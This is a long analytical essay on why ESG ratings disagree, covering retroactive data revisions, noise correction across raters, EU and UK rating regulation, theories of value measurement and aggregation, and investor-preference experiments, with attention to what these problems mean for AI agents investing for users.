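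Liang's *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"* (2021) summarises an early version of the paper, which compared copies of Refinitiv's database downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. In the later copy, 87% of the scores for the same companies and dates were lower. The changes were uneven, so they also affected rankings. Refinitiv had changed its method between the two downloads. Klement, in *I didn't know that, did you?*, reports from the research that typically only 70% to 80% of the companies in the top quarter stayed there after the changes, and less than half did for governance. Applying a new method to earlier years is reasonable because it keeps a company's scores comparable over time, but Klement adds that past scores also changed when the method did not.

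The revisions affect what researchers conclude about investment returns. Companies with higher scores had better stock market performance in the rewritten data, but *Is History Repeating Itself?* found no such relationship in the original data. Liang's summary also links the revisions to companies' past stock returns.

Suppose a company has a score of 50 in 2015 and its share price then doubles. In 2020 the rater raises the 2015 score to 70. If an investor uses the 2020 version of the data to test the rule "buy companies that score above 60", following it would appear to have meant buying the shares before they doubled. But an investor who followed the rule in 2015 would not have bought them, because the score was then 50. A test of whether some criteria would have excluded a company before a labour scandal could be wrong in the same way if the rater lowered the earlier scores after the scandal.

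A spokesperson rejected the allegation that Refinitiv had made unannounced retroactive changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. Whether Refinitiv announced the changes matters for judging its conduct, but the test in the example is flawed either way. If an AI agent looks up a company's 2015 rating today, it may get a number that did not exist in 2015. Using copies of the scores saved at the time avoids this problem. Not every finding depends on the version, though. Christensen and colleagues repeated their main tests with Thomson Reuters' revised scores and got very similar results.

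### Using raters to correct one another

Investors with access to several ratings could choose the one they trust most or take an average. Berg, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, suggest another approach for researchers who want to know how ESG performance relates to something else, such as stock returns. They treat the score $s_i$ from rater $i$ as a company's true ESG performance $Y$ plus an error:

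$$s_i = Y + \eta_i$$

Errors make a real relationship look weaker than it is, because some companies with high scores do not deserve them and some with low scores deserve better. If $\beta$ is the true effect of ESG performance on returns, and nothing else interferes, a regression on one rater's scores will on average give

$$\beta \times \frac{\text{variance of } Y}{\text{variance of } Y + \text{variance of } \eta_i}$$

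If the errors vary as much as true performance does, the estimate will be half the true effect.

To make the correction, the researchers first predict one rater's scores from the other raters' scores, which serve as instrumental variables. The prediction keeps what the raters have in common and leaves out errors that only the first rater makes. The researchers then estimate the effect on returns using the predicted scores instead of the actual ones.

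Berg, Kölbel and colleagues applied a correction for noise to seven raters' scores of 1,297 companies from 2015 to 2020. The correction increased the estimated effects of the scores on stock returns by a median factor of 2.1. They estimated that noise made up between 23.7% and 98.5% of the variation in scores, depending on the rater. Only about 46% of the companies in MSCI's top fifth remained there after the correction, and about the same share remained in the bottom fifth.

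The method needs the raters' errors to be independent. The researchers used a simulation to show how much its results depend on this. They set the true effect at 0.5 and created four ratings, the first much noisier than the rest. In one version all the errors were independent, and in another the fourth rater's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first rater's.

| Method | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
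|---|---|---|
| First rating alone | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Average of all four ratings | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Correction using the other three ratings | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Correction without the fourth rating | 0.52 | 0.52 |

When the raters' errors are independent, the correction comes close to the true effect and does much better than averaging the ratings. If two raters share errors, it does worse than the average unless the researcher removes the fourth rating.

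To find such raters in real data, the researchers tested whether different sets of raters led to the same corrected estimate, and dropped raters until they did. In the analysis of stock returns, they had to drop Moody's in all but two cases, most likely because its errors resembled those of other raters. Moody's also had the highest average correlation with the other six. Truvalue Labs, which uses algorithms to process large amounts of online information, had the noisiest scores and never had a correlation above 0.20 with another rater, but the tests never rejected it. A rater that agrees with its competitors may be repeating their mistakes, and an unusual one can be useful for checking them. (The same applies to averaging scores from several language models, which may also share errors.)

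The correction also assumes that all the raters are trying to measure the same thing. This is plausible for carbon emissions, since a company emits an actual amount whether or not anyone knows it. For an overall rating, Berg, Kölbel and colleagues define true performance by the weights of a "representative ESG investor", so correcting the ratings may not bring someone with unusual priorities any closer to their own view of a company. The method treats any difference of purpose as an error. If one rater measures financial risk and another measures harm to workers, what their scores have in common is not necessarily a better measure of either.

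Shared habits are also a problem. If several raters give low marks for missing data, as the disclosure study suggests, their errors will be similar. The test can detect this when only some raters do it. If all of them did it to the same degree, the corrected estimates would agree and still be wrong. Berg, Kölbel and colleagues consider this an unlikely special case, though an industry-wide habit could come fairly close to it.

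The results are less encouraging for an investor concerned about workers than the headline figure suggests. The correction increased the estimated effect for four of five raters' environmental ratings, but for only two of four raters' social ratings. The researchers expect the method to be more accurate for single indicators, where it is also easier to defend the assumption that raters are measuring the same thing.

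### Standard ratings or standard company data

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Signal in the Noise* that regulators should not try to end the disagreement by making every rater use the same method. They are concerned that this would entrench an imperfect measure, and they also doubt that one set of weights could represent everybody's priorities.

They illustrate the problem with a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three investors rank climate, labour and corruption by importance:

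| Investor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Climate | Labour | Corruption |
| B | Labour | Corruption | Climate |
| C | Corruption | Climate | Labour |

Two of the three investors put climate above labour, two put labour above corruption, and two put corruption above climate. Each investor has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so the regulator could not use a vote to decide which attribute should have the most weight.

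Berg, Jay and colleagues also warn that companies could meet a standard indicator without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, if regulators judged the treatment of disadvantaged groups by the share of management posts those groups hold, companies could reach the required share and go on mistreating them.

They would rather have regulators standardise the data companies publish and require raters to disclose how they measure and combine it. They also want raters to divide ESG into the same categories, so that users can compare scores for labour or water directly. Raters would still differ in their opinions, but would no longer disagree about facts.

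But the argument from priorities is about weights, which contributed only 6% of the divergence in *Aggregate Confusion*. A regulator could leave the weights to investors and standardise how raters measure each attribute. Kim and colleagues, who studied how the choice of peer companies affects scores, conclude that comparable ratings need standard measurement as well as common definitions of industries and peer groups. Christensen and colleagues, who studied company disclosure, think it will reduce disagreement only once raters agree on which figures to use and what counts as good performance.

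Even when raters disclose their methods, users also have to compare them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, estimated that problems with ESG ratings cost the market £495 million a year, largely because asset managers do extra checks, according to Pension Policy International's *UK. FCA unveils ESG ratings proposals; consultation launched*. A private saver is unlikely to read seven raters' methods before choosing a fund.

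Standards seem most useful for matters of fact, such as how to count injuries or whether a company has signed an agreement. They are harder to justify when the choice of indicator expresses a value, such as whether to measure women's share of board seats or the pay gap across the workforce. In that case, companies could publish both figures in a standard form and let investors decide which to use.

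### What the EU and the UK require

The EU and the UK have both chosen to regulate how raters work without prescribing a common method. EU Regulation 2024/3005 came into force on 1 January 2025 and has applied since 2 July 2026. Raters established in the EU need authorisation from ESMA, which also supervises them, and must be open about their methods and sources (A&O Shearman, *EU Regulation on environmental, social and governance rating activities published*, 2024). One aim set out in the recitals is for ratings to be "comparable where possible".

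Under the recitals, a rater must also notify a company before issuing its first rating of that company. The company can ask for the data behind the rating and point out factual errors, but it must not influence the method or the result. This could reduce the measurement divergence caused by such errors, although a company has little reason to report one in its own favour.

The regulation covers scores and opinions that use both an established method and a defined ranking system. It does not cover the sale of raw data, including data on corporate controversies. It also exempts a private rating ordered individually and given only to the person who ordered it. An AI agent that scored companies at one user's request would probably fall under this exemption, so its user could not count on the regulation for an explanation of the method. It is less clear whether a service that sells such scores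 to many users by subscription would be exempt, because the exemption excludes ratings intended for distribution by subscription.

The UK's FCA published its final rules for ESG raters on 3 November 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026). Under the FCA's *PS26/22* (2026), raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028, unless an exclusion applies, so the regime does not yet bind them in December 2026. Investment Week's *FCA sets out regulatory fees for ESG ratings providers* (2026) reports that the FCA outlined its planned fees in late November.

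The UK regime combines the FCA's baseline rules for financial firms with requirements specific to ESG raters. The FCA's December 2025 proposals included public disclosure of methods and data sources, controls on conflicts of interest, and a way for rated companies and users of ratings to correct factual errors. Letting users report errors would help correct those in a company's favour. The FCA did not intend to extend the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles consumers' complaints against financial firms, to ESG ratings, according to Portfolio Adviser's *FCA unveils sweeping plan to regulate ESG ratings by 2028*.

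The UK is also standardising some of the company data that raters use. The FCA's *Climate change and sustainable finance* describes rules from September 2026 that align listed companies' reports with the UK Sustainability Reporting Standards, for accounting periods starting on or after 1 January 2027. But Ingham (2026), in *FCA drops plan for mandatory climate risk reporting by listed firms*, reports that the FCA dropped its plan for compulsory climate reporting because of the cost. Companies will have to comply with the climate standards or explain why they have not. Where a company explains instead of reporting a figure, raters will still have to estimate that figure.

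## Theories of why value-based measures diverge

Better company data would settle some disputes between raters, such as one over how many people were injured at a factory. Theories from measurement research, the philosophy of science, value theory and the economics of contracts explain why other disputes would continue. These theories make different predictions about where raters, or AI agents, will disagree.

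### A contested concept has several defensible measures

Researchers can't directly measure how effective a teacher is or how decently a company behaves. They have to infer such qualities, which they call constructs, from what they can observe, and this requires assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish two kinds of dispute about these assumptions.

Sometimes people agree on what to measure but measure it poorly. Some American health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Black patients often had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs. In one system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. The aim was to help the patients with the greatest needs, so a better indicator of need would fix the problem.

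In other cases people disagree about the construct itself. COMPAS is a program used in the American justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups. Both statements can be true, as an invented example shows:

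| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People labelled high-risk | 60 | 24 |
| Correct labels | 40 (67%) | 16 (67%) |
| Wrong labels, as a share of those who do not reoffend | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the program is fair. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. They think people should debate these understandings openly, as questions of value, because those affected by a program may not be able to follow the debate if it is put in mathematical terms.

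On this theory, better indicators should bring raters into agreement only if they share an understanding of good treatment. If one rater takes good treatment to mean high pay and safe conditions, and another takes it to mean that workers have a say in decisions, they will disagree about a safe, well-paying company that refuses to deal with unions, even with perfect data.

### Some factual claims contain a moral judgement

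Researchers can test the claim that "companies that treat their workers well have lower staff turnover" only after deciding what treating workers well means. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls this a mixed claim, meaning a causal or statistical claim in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. Her main example is well-being, which some psychologists measure by the balance of good and bad emotions, others by life satisfaction, and others by how well people function. A finding that long commutes reduce well-being could hold on one measure and fail on another.

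The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could avoid value judgements by estimating instead of appraising. Appraising a company means endorsing a standard and judging whether the company meets it, while estimating means reporting how far the company meets a standard without endorsing it. A rater could, for example, state only that a company scores 6 out of 10 against a particular labour code. Alexandrova rejects the advice to remove mixed claims from science. For an investor, Nagel's solution would only postpone the judgement, since someone must endorse a standard before using the score to decide whether to buy the shares.

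Alexandrova proposes that researchers make the value judgements in their measures explicit, check whether those judgements withstand disagreement, and consult the relevant parties, who for a labour rating would presumably include workers. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, she complains that the usual ways of testing questionnaires hide value judgements by turning a philosophical problem into a technical one.

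Her theory implies that even a rating all raters agreed on would contain a value judgement. Disclosing such judgements would help investors choose between raters, but it might not reduce the disagreement.

### Values may have no common unit

A rater who adds a safety score to a governance score has to decide how much governance a given amount of safety is worth. There may be no correct answer. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* calls two things incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if they stand in no relation such as better, worse or equally good. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. For example, no unit measures the value of both buying a new car and giving the money to Oxfam, but giving the money may still be morally better. Similarly, an investor can judge that a company with one late filing is better than a company with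 fifty deaths, without knowing how many late filings equal one death.

According to Chang, when values are incommensurable, it is wrong to think of rational choice as maximising some quantity, which is at best a crude rule of thumb. A weighted ESG total is open to the same criticism. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies a similar argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to the design of AI systems and concludes that no correct weights exist for values such as liberty and equality.

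Some options seem impossible even to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be, so the careers do not seem equal either.

Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Some think one career is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others think the word "better" is vague, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Chang holds that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. More information might help an investor who cannot rank two companies if the difficulty is ignorance, but it may not help if the difficulty is vagueness or parity.

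The sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric. Van Bommel, Rasche and Spicer (2023) applied this idea in *From Values to Value*, a study of the history of sustainability reporting in the Netherlands that used 111 interviews from between 2011 and 2021. Early supporters made a moral case for reporting. After standards and indicators followed, people began to link the results to companies' financial value, and eventually they came to understand sustainability itself largely as the set of issues that affect this value. Van Bommel and colleagues call this a "crowding out of morality". A history of one country cannot establish how much of the change was due to measurement, but it is consistent with MSCI and Morningstar Sustainalytics now rating financial risk.

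One theory is that ratings diverge because values have no common unit. If so, raters' weights should still differ even when they agree on attributes and data. Differences in weights accounted for only 6% of the divergence that Berg and colleagues measured, which seems to count against this theory as a main explanation. But raters also make trade-offs within a single attribute, such as between deaths and minor injuries in a safety score, and the 6% does not include those.

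### No instruction covers every case

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructing an AI system to writing a contract. A complete contract would specify what to do in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

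People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. If a vase appears in the path of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room, the worker will walk around it, although the contract does not mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to consult the norms that people use to fill such gaps.

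A current language model, trained on a lot of human writing, would probably avoid the vase. Cases where customs differ are harder. For example, an investor says "avoid companies that use child labour", and the agent finds a company that buys cocoa from family farms where the owners' children help with the harvest. The investor may never have thought about this, and two agents with the same instruction could reasonably make different decisions.

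More detailed criteria do not always help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research on jobs where only some of the work is easy to measure. Teachers paid by their students' test scores, for example, may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, an agent told to choose companies with low injury rates might favour those that leave dangerous work to contractors whose injuries are not counted.

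This theory predicts that raters or agents with identical written criteria will agree on ordinary cases and disagree on unusual ones. Longer criteria would reduce the number of unusual cases but never eliminate them. Economists have therefore studied contracts that people leave incomplete on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more.

### Weighted sums and vetoes

Even after an investor has settled the attributes, indicators and weights, the rule for combining scores involves a moral choice. Suppose an agent compares three companies scored from 0 to 10 on governance and child labour. A low score for child labour means strong evidence that children work for the company or its suppliers.

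| Company | Governance | Child labour | Equal-weight average | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Average, with a veto below 4 on child labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate maker | 10 | 2 | **6.0** | 4.5 | 2 | Excluded |
| Tea company | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3 | **5.5** |
| Biscuit maker | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | **5.0** | **5** | 5.0 |

The chocolate maker comes first under the average because its excellent governance offsets its child labour. Under the veto, nothing can offset child labour, and the tea company comes first. The biscuit maker comes first under the geometric mean (here, the square root of the two scores multiplied together) and when companies are ranked by their lowest score, because both rules favour companies with balanced scores.

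A different set of weights would not turn the average into a veto. If child labour had 80% of the weight, four extra points for governance would still make up for one point lost on child labour. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, describe a family of rules that covers the range between full compensation and none. For scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1, the total is

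$$M_p = \left(w_1x_1^p + w_2x_2^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The ordinary average has $p = 1$. As $p$ approaches 0, the rule becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls without limit, it becomes the lowest score. The rate at which $x_2$ must rise to make up for a small loss in $x_1$ is

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}\left(\frac{x_2}{x_1}\right)^{1-p}$$

Let $x_1$ be the chocolate maker's child labour score and $x_2$ its governance score, with equal weights. One point on child labour is then worth 1 point on governance under the average, 5 under the geometric mean, and 25 at $p = -1$. Choosing $p$ therefore means deciding how quickly child labour becomes harder to offset with good governance as it gets worse.

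An instruction that sounds like a veto may not exclude a company. If the investor tells the agent to give any company with child labour a score of zero for that attribute, and the agent then averages the scores, the chocolate maker still gets 5.0, the same as the biscuit maker. The zero excludes the company only if the agent multiplies the scores or applies a separate rule. Equal weights can also mislead, because if all companies score between 7 and 8 on child labour and anywhere from 0 to 10 on governance, the governance scores will determine nearly every ranking. This is a reason to follow the advice in *Ratings and rankings* (2011) not to present weights as measures of importance.

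Vetoes have drawbacks too, because they depend heavily on the score for one attribute, and raters often disagree more about single attributes than about overall ratings. If the chocolate maker's true score for child labour were 4 instead of 2, its average would rise by only one point, but the veto would no longer exclude it. Combining vetoes can also exclude most companies. Ten independent vetoes that each exclude 10% of companies would leave only about 35%.

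The choice of rule matters most for companies that do very well on one attribute and very badly on another. da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on invented data for ten countries and found similar rankings under most of them. The rankings differed mainly for countries with unbalanced scores and under methods that derive their weights from the data. The researchers state that their preference for limiting how far high scores can offset low ones is a value judgement, which someone who cares only about total well-being could reject.

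### Facts, meanings and priorities

Two analysts who disagree about whether to buy shares in a chocolate maker may disagree about the facts, about what "child labour" means, or about their priorities. To find out which, someone could give both analysts the same evidence and, if they still disagree, the same written definition of child labour. Any disagreement that remains is probably about priorities.

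| Disagreement | Example | What more data can do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many children under 15 work on the farms that supply the company | Settle the question, if the data are reliable |
| Meanings | Whether helping one's parents with the harvest counts as child labour | Show whether the choice of definition affects any decision |
| Priorities | Whether good governance can offset child labour | Show what each choice would cost |

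Data can sometimes make a disagreement about meanings or priorities unimportant. If every farm where the owners' children help also employs other children, counting the owners' children as child labour doesn't change which companies are excluded. If a veto on child labour removes only 1% of a portfolio, an investor may accept it without deciding how much profit they would give up to avoid child labour. Neither result shows which definition or priority is right.

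More data can also increase disagreement about meanings, which may partly explain why Christensen and colleagues found more disagreement about companies that disclosed more.

These categories do not match the division into scope, measurement and weight divergence. Measurement divergence can come from different facts or different meanings, and scope divergence can come from different facts, meanings or judgments of importance. For example, a rater may leave out taxes because it has no data on them, does not consider them part of ESG or considers them unimportant.

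### Is an agent's task easier than a rater's?

A rater chooses its own concept of good conduct and sells the same rating to a whole market. An agent serves one person and can ask what that person means, which should make its task easier. It does not need weights that suit everybody, so it avoids the voting cycle that arises when investors rank climate, labour and corruption differently. The user can decide that helping with the harvest does not count as child labour, or ask for a veto that most investors would not want. The agent can also raise unusual cases as they arise, much as parties to a contract can plan to renegotiate it. Investing often leaves time for such questions, whereas a self-driving car cannot stop to ask its passenger about every risk.

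None of this gives the agent better facts, since the agent depends on much the same company reports as the raters do. The user may also have no settled answer to give. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that an AI system built to maximise a score cannot recognise a choice like the one between the two careers. Its score always ranks one option higher or makes them equal, so it cannot represent a pair of options for which neither is true. Past choices do not solve the problem, because a user who once bought shares in the tea company instead of the chocolate maker may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or formed a preference after long thought, and the record of the purchase looks the same in each case.

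Wang accepts that this argument may not apply directly to language models, which predict text and do not maximise a score over real options. They can easily write that a choice is hard, but Wang finds no study showing that they can distinguish a hard choice from a tie or from uncertainty.

*Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) is more optimistic and assumes that a user who accepts an agent's decisions also accepts the weights they imply. If the user accepts the agent's choice of the tea company over the chocolate maker, and the agent uses a weighted average, child labour must have more than about 54% of the weight. However, a user who vetoes companies over child labour would make the same choice without having any weight in mind, and a user who approved the purchase without thinking may have no view at all.

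Wang suggests, but has not tested, a way for an agent to detect hard choices. The agent would try several sets of weights that the user finds acceptable, and act only if they all lead to the same choice. Suppose the user would accept any weight on child labour from 40% to 60%. At 40% the chocolate maker scores 6.8 to the tea company's 5.0, but at 60% it scores 5.2 to the tea company's 6.0, so the agent should ask the user. The chocolate maker beats the biscuit maker throughout this range, so the agent would choose its shares over the biscuit maker's without asking, even if the user would have wanted its child labour record to rule it out. The method checks only whether the choice depends on the weights, not whether the facts, the definitions or the rule for combining scores are right.

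A user without a settled answer can still benefit from being asked. Wang thinks people often resolve hard choices by deliberating, and a question about a real company gives them something specific to think about. Their answer may then depend partly on how the agent describes the company.

Investors with access to several ESG ratings of the same company can see when the raters disagree. A user who leaves a decision to one agent sees only one result, and cannot tell from it that another reasonable reading of the instruction would have led to a different purchase.

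If an agent does not ask what a user means by their values, or the user does not answer, the agent uses the language model's default interpretation. The same model may serve millions of people, so its developer could end up choosing one concept of good conduct for a whole market, much as an ESG rater does.

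## Surveys and experiments on what investors want

An agent can ask users what they mean by their values, but the answers may not be conclusive. Researchers have studied what investors want by offering them sustainable funds at different prices, asking them why they would buy one, and letting members of a pension fund vote on how to invest their savings. The results varied considerably with the method.

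### Paying the same for ten times the effect

*Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether investors will pay more for a fund that does more good. The researchers recruited experienced private investors from a Dutch investor protection group and offered each of them two funds with the same type of assets, past return and risk rating. One fund had no effect on carbon emissions, while the other saved CO2 because the researchers backed it with verified emission reduction projects. They randomly assigned each investor a version of this second fund in which a €1,000 investment saved either 0.5 or 5 tons. They also expressed these amounts in trees planted, kilometres of air travel and days of an average EU citizen's emissions.

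Each investor then chose between the funds seven times while the researchers adjusted the fees, which showed to within €1.25 how much more the investor would pay for the sustainable fund. For ten investors picked at random, the researchers actually invested €1,000 in line with their choices, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

The researchers repeated the test with 118 dedicated impact investors, most of them millionaires, who had taken courses, joined networks or instructed their advisers in order to do good with their money. As a check on the method, they also ran a version in which the better fund had a higher past return instead of saving CO2.

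| Advantage of the better fund | Average extra fee for the smaller advantage | Average extra fee for one ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 0.5 or 5 tons of CO2 (private investors) | €42.49 | €48.78 |
| Saves 0.5 or 5 tons of CO2 (impact investors) | €48.38 | €49.64 |
| Past return higher by 0.5 or 5 percentage points a year | €12.82 | €121.22 |

Investors paid almost ten times as much for ten times the extra return, but hardly any more for ten times the CO2 savings. The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. With just under 100 private investors in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase, but not one close to tenfold. The published version, *Do Investors Care About Impact?* (2023), reaches the same conclusion.

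Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Afterwards, 95% of the private investors could state exactly how much CO2 their fund saved, and those offered a fund that saved 5 tons rated its contribution to the climate more highly than those offered one that saved 0.5 tons. But both groups felt equally good about choosing the sustainable fund, and the investors who felt best about it tended to pay the most. Heeb and colleagues conclude that people pay for this feeling, which economists call a warm glow.

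Investors were slightly more sensitive to the amount saved when they saw two sustainable funds side by side. One group would pay €31.09 for a fund that saved 0.5 tons and €40.07 for one that saved 5 tons. A separate group would pay €28.01 for a fund that saved 0.05 tons and €36.89 for one that saved 0.5 tons. Investors would therefore pay about €6 more for the fund that saved 0.5 tons when it was the better of the two.

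By contrast, people did pay more for companies that did more good in two experiments that Heeb and colleagues discuss, one by Bonnefon and colleagues and one by Brodback and colleagues. In both, the companies did good by donating to charity, so participants could compare the euros donated with the euros they paid. Heeb and colleagues suggest that expressing an investment's effects in money could make investors more sensitive to the size of those effects.

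### What an agent should make of "invest sustainably"

Suppose a user tells an agent to invest €1,000 sustainably, and the agent finds two funds like those in the experiment. Based on the fees people are willing to pay, saving the additional 4.5 tons of CO2 is worth less than €10. But the private investors also estimated that saving a ton costs about €99 on average, or more than €440 for 4.5 tons. If the more effective fund cost €20 more, an agent that relied on the fees would reject it, while one that relied on the estimate would choose it.

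Which is better depends on what the user wants. Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2024), in *Sustainable Investing in Practice*, distinguish between clients who want to avoid companies that conflict with their values and clients who want to improve how companies behave. Paying the same whether a fund saves half a ton or five makes sense for someone who only wants to avoid profiting from pollution, but not for someone who wants to reduce it. The two aims can also conflict. Some of the fund managers Edmans and colleagues surveyed said that ethical restrictions had kept them from buying shares in badly behaved companies that they could have helped to improve.

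An agent could ask the user which of these they want, but users who want to have an effect may be wrong about what investing achieves. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs about the climate impact of green investing*, asked how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The median answer was 10% among retail investors and 2% among academic experts, whose most common answer was zero. Retail investors who learned the experts' views lowered their own estimates and were willing to pay less for a green fund.

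So investors respond to some information about effects. They may care whether a fund has a real effect but pay little attention to how large that effect is, which would fit both studies. If so, an agent that buys a green fund without mentioning the experts' doubts could be buying something the user would not have wanted.

### Different reasons for the same purchase

For *Four facts about ESG beliefs and investor portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025) surveyed American clients of the fund company Vanguard in sixteen rounds between June 2021 and December 2023 and linked the answers to what the clients owned. In one question, they asked for the most important reason to invest in ESG funds.

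| Most important reason to invest | All responses | Responses from owners of ESG funds |
|---|---|---|
| It is the right thing to do | 24% | 48% |
| It protects against climate risk | 22% | 25% |
| It will earn more than the market | 6% | 15% |
| No specific reason | 48% | 13% |

Nearly half of all responses gave no specific reason, but only about 3.4% of respondents owned ESG funds, and most of those owners did give a reason. Li and Yu (2025) put the same question to ten language models in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, and none of them chose "no specific reason".

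Investors with different motives need different portfolios. Someone who wants protection against climate risk needs companies that will do well if the climate gets worse, such as a maker of flood barriers, even if it treats its workers badly. Someone who invests on ethical grounds might refuse to own that company. People who share a motive can also have different priorities. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of retail investors who differed in how much they valued the environmental, social and governance parts, and a single ESG score cannot reflect those differences.

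Respondents expected ESG investments to earn about 2.1 percentage points less per year than the stock market over ten years. Those with moral reasons for ESG investing still cared about returns. Among people who called it the right thing to do, 11% of those who expected ESG investments to beat the market by more than half a percentage point owned an ESG fund, compared with 4% of those who expected them to trail it by more than half a point. An agent that took "it's the right thing to do" as a reason to ignore returns would probably misread most of these people.

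Vanguard's clients are not typical savers. The respondents were 63 years old on average and had about $684,000 with the company. Vanguard offers few ESG funds, so some respondents may have wanted one it did not sell. The question also allowed only one answer, so respondents could not report mixed motives.

### Managers who won't give up returns and members who will

Many people leave these decisions to a professional. Edmans and colleagues surveyed 509 managers of share funds between November 2023 and February 2024, of whom 219 ran funds marketed as sustainable. They asked whether the managers would tolerate companies giving up shareholder returns to improve their environmental and social performance. Only 27% would accept a loss of one basis point a year, which is €1 on an investment of €10,000. Among managers of sustainable funds, 30% would.

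The managers said that their legal duty to clients prevented them from accepting lower returns. Yet 72% said that fund rules, company policies, clients' wishes or concern for reputation had changed their decisions on environmental or social grounds. Edmans and colleagues suggest that both can be true because it is hard to write a contract telling a manager to maximise a particular mixture of profit and good conduct. Clients can instead choose a fund that bans certain companies and let the manager earn as much as possible from the rest. The restrictions then express the client's values, and the manager need not share those values or know how much return the client would give up for them. An agent that treats a user's values as a list of banned companies works the same way.

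Pension fund members have been much more willing to accept a loss. For *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021), Bauer, Ruof and Smeets worked with a Dutch fund that was already pressing companies to act on three of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a list of aims such as ending poverty. Members voted on whether to add a fourth, and the board had promised to follow the result. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, 67.9% voted for the expansion and 10.8% against. Two thirds were willing to expand this work even when they expected it to hurt returns, and support remained strong after the fund put the decision into effect.

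The same fund, Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, which serves shop workers, later held a vote with more money at stake. In it, 13,619 members chose whether the fund should stop, maintain or expand its lending to projects with social or environmental aims (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Investor Democracy*). The fund warned them that such lending could reduce their pensions. Of those with an opinion, 47.9% wanted to expand it and 15.6% wanted to stop. The board committed to raising this lending from €300 million to €1.2 billion.

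These votes are better evidence than a survey without consequences, but they differ from a purchase. One vote among thousands is unlikely to decide the outcome, so members can support a good cause with almost no effect on their own pensions. Someone might also accept a lower pension if every other member does, but refuse to do so alone. An agent therefore can't infer from a user's support for a pension fund policy how much return to give up in that user's private account.

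### Preferences formed while answering

People can reverse a preference when the form of the question changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that showed this with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a larger prize, for example a 90% chance of $4 and a 10% chance of $40. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price both. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments and ran their own in 1979, with real money, but found the same reversals.

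A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose. If so, people sometimes construct a preference from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than recalling one they already have.

An experiment that Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic published in 1988 is closer to an investor's problem, because it set human harm against money. Participants compared two road safety programmes:

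| Programme | Expected casualties a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

About two thirds of those who were asked to choose preferred X, which costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more casualties. Other participants did not see the cost of X and had to say what cost would make it as attractive as Y. Nearly all named less than $55 million, which implies that they would have preferred Y at the actual costs. People tend to favour the option that is better on the more important attribute when they choose, but give money more weight when they have to fill in an amount.

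An agent could get conflicting answers from one user, depending on how it asks. The user might choose a clothing company with safe factories over a more profitable one with dangerous factories, but then, when asked how much return they would give up for safer factories, name a figure too small to justify that choice. The agent has no obvious reason to treat either answer as the real preference. It can ask both questions and show the user the conflict, which at least makes clear that the user hasn't settled the trade-off.

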